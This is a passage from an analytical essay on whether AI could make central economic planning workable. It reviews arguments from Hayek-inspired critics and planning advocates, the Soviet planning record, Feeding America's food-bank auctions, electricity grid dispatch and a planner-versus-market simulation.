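Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return to effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could get without headquarters. Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.45. If headquarters can keep track of five cafés, λ must be above 3.1. If AI lets it keep track of all ten, a λ of 1.55 is enough.

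Nobody has measured λ or α for a real company, so the formula shows only the direction of AI's effect, and even that is uncertain. Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge, including what it knows about marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters. AI could give a café owner the forecasting skills of a large company, and she might then leave the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect central control to prevail where the cafés depend heavily on one another. They note that the four largest firms' share of American retailing has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of that rise came before generative AI, so it is weak evidence about what AI will do.

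The model is also about the size of firms, not about replacing markets. It adds up the company's gains in a single unit, and Mises said planners would lack such a unit. Goldfarb has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from this model, and they seem justified.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several limits, including unusual tastes and rare situations on which a model has little data. In their conference slides, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) answer that raising such limits "fights the premise of the workshop", which was about AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. On that premise, AI can by definition learn people's cognitive skills. But it would still lack local facts, such as that a lorry in Leeds is half empty, unless somebody or something reported them.

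### Predicting what people want

*Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) describes how planners could track what consumers want without asking them. People would earn tokens they could spend in shops but not pass on. Suppose the shops receive 1,000 apples and 1,000 pears a day and charge 3 tokens for each. At that price, customers want 1,300 apples and 700 pears, so the shops raise the price of apples to 4 and cut the price of pears to 2, and both sell out. If each fruit costs 3 to produce, measured in shadow prices, the planners then order more apples and fewer pears. Cockshott and Cottrell had proposed the same procedure with costs measured in hours of labour.

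The procedure reacts to recent sales, which is a problem for apples, because new trees take years to bear fruit. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest that machine learning could forecast demand from past purchases. They claim only that the forecasts might move production in the right direction, as markets do, not that they would be perfect. If planners keep shops open, they also need to predict just total sales, not what each person will buy.

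In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli asks for far more. A plan for a town of 1,000 people must give each of them exactly the car, or other good, that they would have chosen in a free market. To do that for one resident, Sarah, planners would have to know that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount. This standard favours the market by definition, since people in a free market always get what they would have chosen in one. Planners also wouldn't need to know about the discount if Sarah could spend tokens on a car, because she could take it into account herself.

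Megger accepts that models can predict much of what people do, but argues that unforeseen events are always possible, that people's preferences are never complete, and that no forecast gives anyone a reason to act well. Unforeseen events are a problem for shopkeepers as well as planners. The point about preferences is partly testable. If people form their wants only when they choose, records of their earlier choices should be little help in predicting the next one. Better predictions would not answer his last point, which is about incentives.

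### Do the data depend on markets?

Planners also have to value machines and materials, which no household buys. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that better computing cannot replace the discoveries people make by competing in a market. They use "technosocialism", a term from King and Petty's 2021 book *The Rise of Technosocialism*, to mean socialism that relies on AI. They call it old wine in "an irrelevant new bottle" because Lange had already mistaken a problem of knowledge for one of computation (reprinted in the P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*).

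One of their complaints, according to Dapprich and Greenwood, is that such schemes assume planners already know which methods of production are economical. Dapprich and Greenwood answer that a planning program can start with every technically possible method and pick out the economical ones. They are right, since the linear program for the widget factory rejected method A without being instructed to. But it could choose only among the methods on its list. Dapprich and Greenwood hope that shadow prices would guide inventors to new methods, as market prices do, and they admit that planners would still have to find ways to motivate those inventors.

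The economist Lynne Kiesling argues more generally, in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, that data appear only when people act on their knowledge in an economy with prices. She defines knowledge as perception, interpretation and judgment, so by her definition no collection of data can amount to knowledge. The definition may be reasonable, but it doesn't show that a plan computed from data would be bad.

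Her claim about where data come from is more useful, because parts of it could be shown to be false. A sensor on a kiln works no matter who owns the kiln, and shops that accept tokens still produce sales records. The data that would disappear are the bids firms make for machines and materials. A manager's bid for a machine reflects her guess about what she could do with it, including ideas she has told nobody, while shadow prices reflect only reported uses.

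Planners could train a model on decades of bids before abolishing the market. Mises expected planners to get by for a time on remembered methods, and the model would retain much more information than they could remember. But if a chemist then invented a battery that needs no lithium, the model's estimates of what lithium is worth to battery makers would be wrong, and there would be no new bids to correct them. The planners would have to rely on the chemist's report. How quickly the model went out of date would depend on how fast methods and wants changed, which is an empirical question.

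Gmeiner and Harper worry more about bad data than missing data. A wrong figure for a steel mill's output would distort the plans of everyone who uses steel, then the plans of their customers. People also deceive sensors. Drivers have put mannequins in their passenger seats to use carpool lanes, and a manager who wants more materials would have similar reasons to fake a reading. Gmeiner and Harper call the problem of filtering such data "largely insurmountable", but they don't measure it. AI has improved enormously since the journal version of their paper came out in 2022, but those improvements are also available to people who want to fake readings.

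Gmeiner and Harper raise a subtler problem about innovation. A planning system has to detect departures from the plan, but entrepreneurs innovate by departing from it. Software that looks for anomalies may have trouble distinguishing a brickmaker who tries drying bricks with waste heat from one who is stealing fuel. Planners could exempt small businesses, as China did when it let firms "grow out of the plan" and sell what they made beyond their quotas. Gmeiner and Harper expect a successful firm to lose its exemption as it grows, which would discourage its founder from expanding further. That is plausible, but it depends on the rules the planners choose.

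### Who tells the machine what to want?

Kiesling quotes the economist Steven Phelan, who wrote that "humans tell the AI what to care about". She concludes that AI cannot do economic calculation without human input. Even if she is right, her objection applies only to planning without people. Planners could tell a model what to pursue, just as shareholders tell a company to pursue profit.

It is harder to tell a machine learning system precisely enough what goal to pursue. Gmeiner and Harper give the example of a drug that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and extends a dying patient's life by two or three months. A system told to preserve life would provide the drug, while one told to improve health as much as possible for the money would treat someone else. If planners told it only to cut excessive health spending, it might stop treating old people. Someone therefore has to settle in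 advance many questions that people in a market settle as they arise. Public health services already write rules to settle such questions for medicines, but a planned economy would need them for everything.

Gmeiner and Harper also say that without market prices nobody could know the best use of a resource, even with perfect information. But they define the best use as whatever the person who pays the most wants to do with it, so planners who allocate resources any other way fail by definition, even if people live well under their plans.

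Some advocates of planning don't want software to make these choices. ZNetwork's *How to Make a Pencil* proposes combining algorithms with protocols that let people bring their own aims and practical knowledge to production decisions. This avoids Kiesling's objection, but the protocols would then have to communicate much of the information that Hayek thought prices communicate.

Martinelli tries to show that AI cannot help planners even in principle. He sorts agents into three kinds. An active agent responds to a trigger, as a speed camera does. A reactive agent finds its own way to a goal that somebody else has set, as a chess program does. A proactive agent creates new goals, like a person who abruptly leaves the office for a walk by the lake. His argument is then:

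1. An economy needs proactive agents to keep up with changing wants and techniques.
2. Only individual human beings are proactive. AI systems get their goals from developers, data or users, and organisations get theirs from their members.
3. Central planning leaves no room for individuals to pursue their own goals in production.
4. So central planning cannot do what a market does, whatever AI it uses.

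The second premise depends on what counts as a new goal. In one of Martinelli's examples, an entrepreneur decides to buy copper abroad and so begins to care about traffic in the Suez Canal. But she does this to make a profit, and a program told to make a profit could choose the same intermediate goal. If the program's goal doesn't count as new because a human supplied the original aim, no program could be proactive, even one that started a hundred successful businesses. In a footnote, Martinelli accepts that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) would be proactive, but he thinks it "reasonable to assume" that it is impossible in principle. That is a prediction about technology, so his conclusion is less purely conceptual than he intends.

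The third premise is also doubtful. Martinelli treats companies as only reactive, yet they innovate, because the people in them have ideas. A planning office also employs people. He answers that managers under a plan must obey the planning board. That may well stifle them, but then the obstacle is the board's rules rather than the kind of agent the board is.

### When everyone has a model

AI might also make an economy harder to plan by making everyone in it cleverer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig touch on this when they say that machines themselves multiply the contingencies a contract has to cover. They call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

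Suppose a ministry uses a model to forecast the price of copper. If traders have models as good as the ministry's, they will anticipate its purchases and buy first, which changes the price it was trying to forecast. This is a problem for a government that plans part of a market economy, but less so for one that plans the whole economy, where there would be no rival traders. But managers in a fully planned economy could use their own models to write false reports that the planners' software would not detect.

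Private firms would face the same race, because each would be trying to predict competitors with equally good tools. The objection favours markets only if a firm can cope with unpredictable competitors more easily than a planner can cope with an unpredictable economy. Hayek would say it can, since the firm needs to watch only a few prices. Economists could test for the effect by checking whether demand forecasts get worse in industries where more firms adopt AI.

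### What would count as evidence?

Gmeiner and Harper propose a version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human. In their version, AI can plan an economy if its results are indistinguishable from those of a market. They admit that a planned economy has no market version to compare it with, and suggest asking instead whether people cooperate willingly and feel no more coerced than in a market. Another flaw is that an economy that did much better than a market would fail the test, because people could easily tell the two apart.

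Smaller tests would be more informative. Researchers could train a model on what firms paid for materials and machines up to some date, then give it only physical data, such as stocks and output, from after that date. If its valuations soon became useless, that would support the claim that planning data depend on markets. Valuations that stayed accurate through several years of new products and shortages would count against it. Even then, the physical data would come from firms that were still following market prices, so a further test would be needed. A large company could let some factories bid for machine time, allocate it to others by forecasts and shadow prices, and see which group adapted better to an unexpected change.

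Machine learning's predictions could be tested on new products. Gmeiner and Harper cite research in which about 40% of new consumer products failed, although the firms that launched them presumably expected success. If models could reliably identify the failures before launch, planners could avoid a kind of waste that occurs in markets. If models predicted no better than the firms, planners would have to experiment and fail as often as firms do, and they would need some way to decide when to stop.

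The obvious test of Martinelli's claim is a business that a model runs by itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention one from 2025, in which Anthropic let a model make every key decision for a small shop. It made some absurdly bad choices and no profit, but that model is now far out of date. If a newer model found products nobody had thought of selling, and profited from them for years against human competitors, Martinelli would have to give up his second premise or say that the success didn't count because a human had asked for a profit.

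## What happened when central allocation was tried or tested?

The Soviet Union ran the largest trial of central planning, from the late 1920s to the end of the 1980s. Its planners relied mainly on material balances and never solved anything like Shalizi's linear program. A material balance is an account for a single good that compares the total amount available in a year with all its planned uses.

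### How Soviet planners balanced the economy

Linz, in *Material Balances*, gives the condition that planners tried to meet for each good:

output + stocks + imports = use by industry + use by households + exports

Each year Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, sent provisional targets to enterprises. The enterprises replied with lists of the inputs they would need, and the planners tried to match the supply of each good to its planned uses by changing quantities. They did not raise the prices of goods that ran short.

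Suppose steel mills can make 100 tonnes, stocks and imports add 10, and users ask for 120. The planners could tell the mills to make 10 tonnes more, but the mills would then need more coal and the mines would need more steel, so both accounts would again be out of balance. Cockshott and Cottrell's program repeats such corrections until the totals stop changing. Soviet planners often cut the requests instead. Kushnirsky (1982), a former researcher at a Soviet planning institute, explains that they balanced supply against "satisfied" demand, which was usually lower than what users had requested. Every department used the same norms, which fixed the amount of input per unit of output. If a ministry received a tenth less steel, the planners could therefore lower its output target to match.

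For the 1981 annual plan, Gosplan drew up more than 2,000 balances, or about one for every 6,000 of the 12 million products Nove counted. The government approved a balance for coal as a whole and for the main coalfields, and Gosplan then divided the total by grade and quality. For many manufactured goods, the details came only after the planners had set production targets. Factories then used whatever material was available in place of what they needed, which raised costs and lowered quality.

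In 1972 and 1973, while preparing a fifteen-year plan, the planners tried a better method. They asked every ministry how much material and energy it used per unit of output, so that they could build an input-output table. Each ministry's institutes divided the inputs the ministry had requested by its output target. A ministry that planned 1,000 tractors and asked for 6,000 tonnes of steel would therefore have reported 6 tonnes a tractor, even if 5 were enough. Unlike true technical figures, these became unusable when Gosplan changed the target, and repeating the whole exercise after every change would have cost too much. According to Kushnirsky, Gosplan considered the project largely a failure.

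A Soviet project to computerise planning began in the late 1960s and eventually involved hundreds of organisations. Its chief designer admitted that the first stage produced no common database and that people still processed some figures by hand between one part of the system and the next. The official in charge classed 90 per cent of the work on annual plans as direct calculation, not optimisation. So we cannot judge from the Soviet record how well planners would do with a modern solver and good data.

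### What the growth record can show

By Western estimates, Soviet output grew 5.7 per cent a year in the 1950s but only about 2 per cent a year in the early 1980s. *Economic Growth, Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry, puts Soviet output per head at about 20 per cent of the American level in 1928 and 30 per cent in 1990. Some Western estimates made at the time were much higher, at about half the American level in the mid-1970s.

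By any of these figures, a large economy without a market for capital goods operated for six decades and grew for most of them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such an economy is literally impossible, unless Salerno is right that Soviet planners managed by copying the capitalist world. It fits better with Mises's milder claim that planners cannot tell how much they are wasting. Growth figures show how much an economy produced, but not how much it could have produced with the same resources.

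The slowdown is equally ambiguous, because several things were wrong at once. One problem was that managers had reasons to lie. Linz reports that bonuses for meeting output targets could reach 60 per cent of the monthly wage. Since managers expected high targets, they asked for more inputs than they needed and claimed less capacity than they had. Norms gave them another reason to hide what they could do. Kushnirsky says that planners based the norms on past use and corrected them for expected gains in efficiency, so managers tried to keep the norms from becoming too demanding.

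Politicians also kept changing the plans. Markevich and Gregory's *Soviet Planning Archives* (2003) uses the formerly secret files of two industrial ministries to study planning in the 1930s. Gosplan, the state planning agency, had only about 700 specialists. In 1937 most metal producers did not receive final approval of that year's plans until August or September. Until then they worked from provisional agreements, which any superior body could change. One steelworks had its target for marketed output raised by 30 per cent mid-quarter. In early 1933 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, changed an approved plan for distributing vehicles. It tripled one region's allocation and ordered that 90 per cent of cars go to the bodies that controlled farms. Markevich and Gregory conclude that these two decisions alone made the original plan unworkable.

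A late plan doesn't prove that an economy is unplanned, as they point out, since public universities often receive their budgets late too. But late plans make the effect of planning hard to measure. Suppose a tractor factory stops work because it has no steel. The planners may not have known that it needed a special grade, another factory may have exaggerated its needs and hoarded the steel, a minister may have diverted it, or nobody may have had time to correct the steel balance after the coal balance changed. The output figures are the same in all four cases, so even Boettke and Leeson did not try to separate the effects of poor incentives from those of the lack of calculation.

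To separate these causes, economists would need cases where only one of them changed, such as two similar ministries with working computers in only one. The computer project never provided such a comparison. Kushnirsky thought better planning methods would have made little difference anyway, because forces other than planners' decisions determined how the economy performed. This was an informed opinion, but he could not test it either.

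### From a queue to an auction for donated food

Feeding America, a US charity, provides a much cleaner comparison because its aims and members stayed the same when it replaced central assignment with bidding in 2005. It supplies about 210 regional food banks with food donated by manufacturers and shops. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the change. Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped design the new system and so was not a neutral observer.

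Under the old system, food banks waited in a queue, and their position depended on how much food they had been offered relative to the number of poor people in their area. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload, and a refusal counted against it just as an acceptance would. The system achieved its stated aim, because a food bank with 1 per cent more need received 1.01 per cent more food by weight.

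Feeding America could measure poverty from the centre, but it didn't know what food banks already had on their shelves or which ones had refrigerator space that week. Food banks got about three quarters of their food from other donors, and Feeding America knew little about those donations. The committee that redesigned the system kept hearing about the Idaho Food Bank, which had been offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them.

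In the new system, food banks bid for truckloads with an internal currency called shares, which they cannot exchange for money. Auctions take place twice a day, and each food bank submits one sealed bid for any load it wants. Every night the centre redistributes the shares spent that day in proportion to need, so a food bank in a poor area has more to spend. Smaller food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly. Bids can go as low as minus 2,000 shares for loads that nobody wants to collect. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auctions still run twice a day.

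The bids produced prices that nobody had expected. The old system had treated a pound of cereal as equal to a pound of fresh produce, but from 2005 to 2011 a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of produce. Food banks wanted vegetables, but many already had so many that another truckload was worth almost nothing to them.

Food banks with good local donors favoured prized food over cheap food, but they left many of their shares unspent and ended up with less of both than under the old system. Their saving lowered prices for the others. On average, food banks that favoured cheap food ended up with 66 per cent more of it, and 10 per cent more prized food, than the old system would have given them. Much of the gain came from meeting needs that changed quickly. If we ignore differences in saving, food banks that favoured cheap food across the whole five years took about 20 per cent more of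 it than an equal split would have given them. When Prendergast reclassified food banks every two months, the figure was 94 per cent. Knowledge of these changing needs is the kind Hayek had in mind when he wrote about the circumstances of time and place.

### How large was the gain, and what caused it?

A later article, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022), estimated that the change raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or 115 million dollars a year. Food banks also chose loads closer to home, which saved another 16 million. The estimate depends heavily on the method, since an earlier version of the article put the gain at almost one extra pound of food for every pound allocated.

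Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds, but the auctions may not have caused all of that increase. Prendergast wrote in a 2015 draft that it had many possible causes and that the new system's effect was hard to isolate. Part of the increase is clearly linked to the auctions, because in the first seven months food banks used them to offer 12 million pounds of their own surplus, which they could not do under the old system.

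Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, tried to find out which features of the new system mattered. Altmann used data on 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017 to estimate what each food bank needed, then simulated how the same food banks would have fared under other rules. The auctions were worth as much as 32.7 per cent more food. The gain had three parts:

| Change to the old system | Share of the gain |
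|---|---|
| Offering each load to every food bank, not just about ten | 16% |
| Letting food banks bid, so that a load goes to whoever values it most | 36% |
| Auctioning loads together instead of one at a time | 48% |

The last change matters because a food bank that sees only one load has to guess when the next offer will come. In the simulation, food banks in the old queue were about three times as likely to accept a given load, including loads that another food bank needed more.

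Only about a third of the gain came directly from bids that showed how strongly each food bank wanted a load. A central office could also show everyone the day's loads and ask for their choices without using bids. Altmann could not simulate this because the calculation was too hard, so nobody knows how much of the 48 per cent it would capture. The ranges around the second and third estimates are also wide.

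The old queue was a weak form of central planning, since it collected no records of stocks and optimised nothing. Prendergast reports that even a better-designed central system could not have come close to matching the auctions with the information the centre had, but the centre could have tried to get more. In Altmann's model, changes in stocks account for 93 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in bids. The model attributes most short-term changes in need to stocks by assumption, so the true share may be lower. Software can record stocks, so a fairer comparison would be between the auctions and a centre that knew the stocks in every warehouse and refrigerator.

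The case supports Hayek's claim that prices can reveal knowledge a centre lacks. It offers less support for private ownership, because the centre still decides what everyone has to spend, as Lange's planners would have done, and no food bank can turn its shares into profit. John Arnold, a member of the design committee who ran a food bank in Michigan, told Prendergast at the start that he was a socialist who didn't believe in markets. He became one of the system's most enthusiastic users. Prendergast suggests seeing the result "not as a victory for markets per se" but as a way to combine choice with fairness. The food had also already been produced, so the case doesn't show how to value capital goods such as blast furnaces.

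### Electricity grids

Electricity grids combine bids with a large central calculation. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and a line that carries too much power can fail, so somebody has to coordinate all the power stations at once. In much of the United States, an independent grid operator does this. Every day, power companies tell the operator how much electricity each station could produce in each hour of the next day and at what price, including the cost of starting it up. The operator's computers look for the cheapest schedule that meets demand without overloading any line. On the day itself, they run a smaller calculation every few minutes.

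The same calculation produces a price for each place on the grid. Suppose a northern station can produce 100 megawatts at a cost of 20 per megawatt-hour, and a southern one can produce 100 at 50. The north needs 40 megawatts and the south needs 60. If the line between them could carry any amount, the northern station would supply everyone. If the line can carry only 40 megawatts, the northern station produces 80 and the southern one produces 20. One more megawatt-hour would then cost 20 in the north and 50 in the south, so those are the two local prices. They are shadow prices, like those in the widget factory, and nobody had to bargain over them. Another megawatt of capacity on the line would save the difference, 30, each hour.

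Fixed costs make it computationally hard to decide which power stations to start, but grid operators still schedule them centrally. Their software stops once it can show that the schedule is within a small margin of the best possible one. Central optimisation can therefore be useful even when the problem is hard in the worst case, at least for one product with well-understood physics.

The knowledge still comes from the companies' offers, and it is only as accurate as those offers. If the southern station asked for 80 instead of 50, the operator would have to accept, because no other station could supply the last 20 megawatts. The computer would then correctly calculate a southern price of 80. Regulators therefore limit what companies may ask for when they face too little competition, and to do this they must estimate the companies' true costs.

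Central dispatch can also work without bids. Until 1990, Britain's nationalised electricity board ran its own stations roughly in order of their running costs. But it kept its accounts in money, and the costs of its fuel and equipment depended partly on markets outside the industry. American power companies also use market prices for gas and turbines when they decide what to offer. Mises would have called both systems an oasis in a market economy. Grids show that a computer can calculate good local prices from the costs it receives, but they don't show where those costs would come from if no industry had a market.

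### A simulated contest between a planner and two markets

A simulation can test a planner and a market on the same economy, which has never happened in history. Fernández Salguero built one with 150 sectors, 140 firms and ten regions. Each run created an imaginary economy and scored the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and violations of rights. The overall score was a weighted average, calculated with 25 different sets of weights, and lower was better.

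The planner received a noisy estimate of demand, used an input-output table to work out how much each sector should produce, and gave priority to essential goods. In the first market, firms adjusted output according to expected profit, and prices rose during shortages and fell during surpluses. The second market had smoother prices and larger reserves.

| | Planner | First market | Second market |
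|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, ten main economies | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Mean loss, five further economies | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Unmet demand for essentials in a fuel shortage | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner beat the second market in every economy and with every set of weights. It also won in another hundred economies, and a search found no conditions that would make it lose. But Fernández Salguero warns that the results are not evidence that planning works better in practice, because the program favours the planner in several ways.

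The planner used the table that shows which goods go into which others, while the firms neither used it nor bought any inputs. This made production easier for the firms in some respects, since they needed no materials, but it also meant that no firm responded to demand from other industries. The scoring treated all of the planner's output as available to consumers. In Cockshott and Cottrell's example, an economy has to mine 34,896 tons of coal to deliver 20,000 to consumers. If a planner mined only 25,000 tons, consumers would go short, but their demand would count as met under this kind of scoring.

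The program also placed each firm in a sector at random and never let it move. With 140 firms and 150 sectors, about 59 sectors should be empty on average. In the economy that Fernández Salguero checked, 61 sectors (40.7 per cent) were empty. No new firm could enter an empty sector, however high the price rose. The planner set a target for every sector and didn't have to wait for anyone to build a factory.

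Empty sectors probably don't explain the whole result. If 41 per cent of essential sectors had no firm and supplied nothing, the remaining sectors would still have to leave about 63 per cent of their own demand unmet for the total unmet essential demand to reach 78 per cent. Real fuel shortages are rarely that severe, so the model seems to misrepresent how firms behave even in sectors that have them.

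The scoring rules gave the planner other advantages. The program set the planner's rights violations to zero, so no search could find a case where it violated any. Another rule, which had no equivalent for the markets, raised the planner's supply of essential goods towards 94 per cent of demand whenever capacity allowed. Unmet demand for essentials was one of the main things the score measured.

### How the simulation begs the question

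The planner's most important advantage was its information. Its estimate of demand was off by only about 3 per cent on average. It also had the true capacity and labour needs of every sector, and it received an average of the hidden local information in each region. Because the programmer assumed from the start that most of the important knowledge can reach a planner, the planner's victory can't count against Hayek's premise that some of it cannot.

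A simulation could beg the question in the market's favour just as easily. A programmer could hide all local facts from the planner, give them to the firms, and then announce that the market uses knowledge better. Fernández Salguero warns against both mistakes, and says that a fair test would need at least the following:

- **The same production methods.** Firms would have to buy the inputs they use, and planners would have to wait for deliveries and new factories. The score would count only what reaches consumers.
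- **Separate knowledge for each participant.** A household would know its own wants and a firm its own methods. Planners would learn about them from reports, sensors and audits that cost money and could be wrong or dishonest.
- **Entry and investment.** Firms could move into a neglected sector if they paid the cost, and planners would pay the same cost to expand it.
- **Interchangeable rules.** Either system could have emergency reserves or strict protection of rights, so that researchers could measure the effect of each rule separately from the effect of planning.
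- **Real data.** The model would have to reproduce known facts about an actual economy before anyone used it to predict what would happen under a different system.
- **Independent tests.** Another team would design new kinds of economy after the programmers had finished both systems.

Fernández Salguero expects that these changes would probably reduce the number of cases in which the planner always wins.

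Innovation would be the hardest part to make fair. The current program includes it only as a penalty, and nobody invents anything. A better version could let managers and entrepreneurs search for new methods, but the programmer would have to decide which methods exist and how good each side is at finding them. Unless those choices were based on studies of how real organisations innovate, they could determine the winner in advance.
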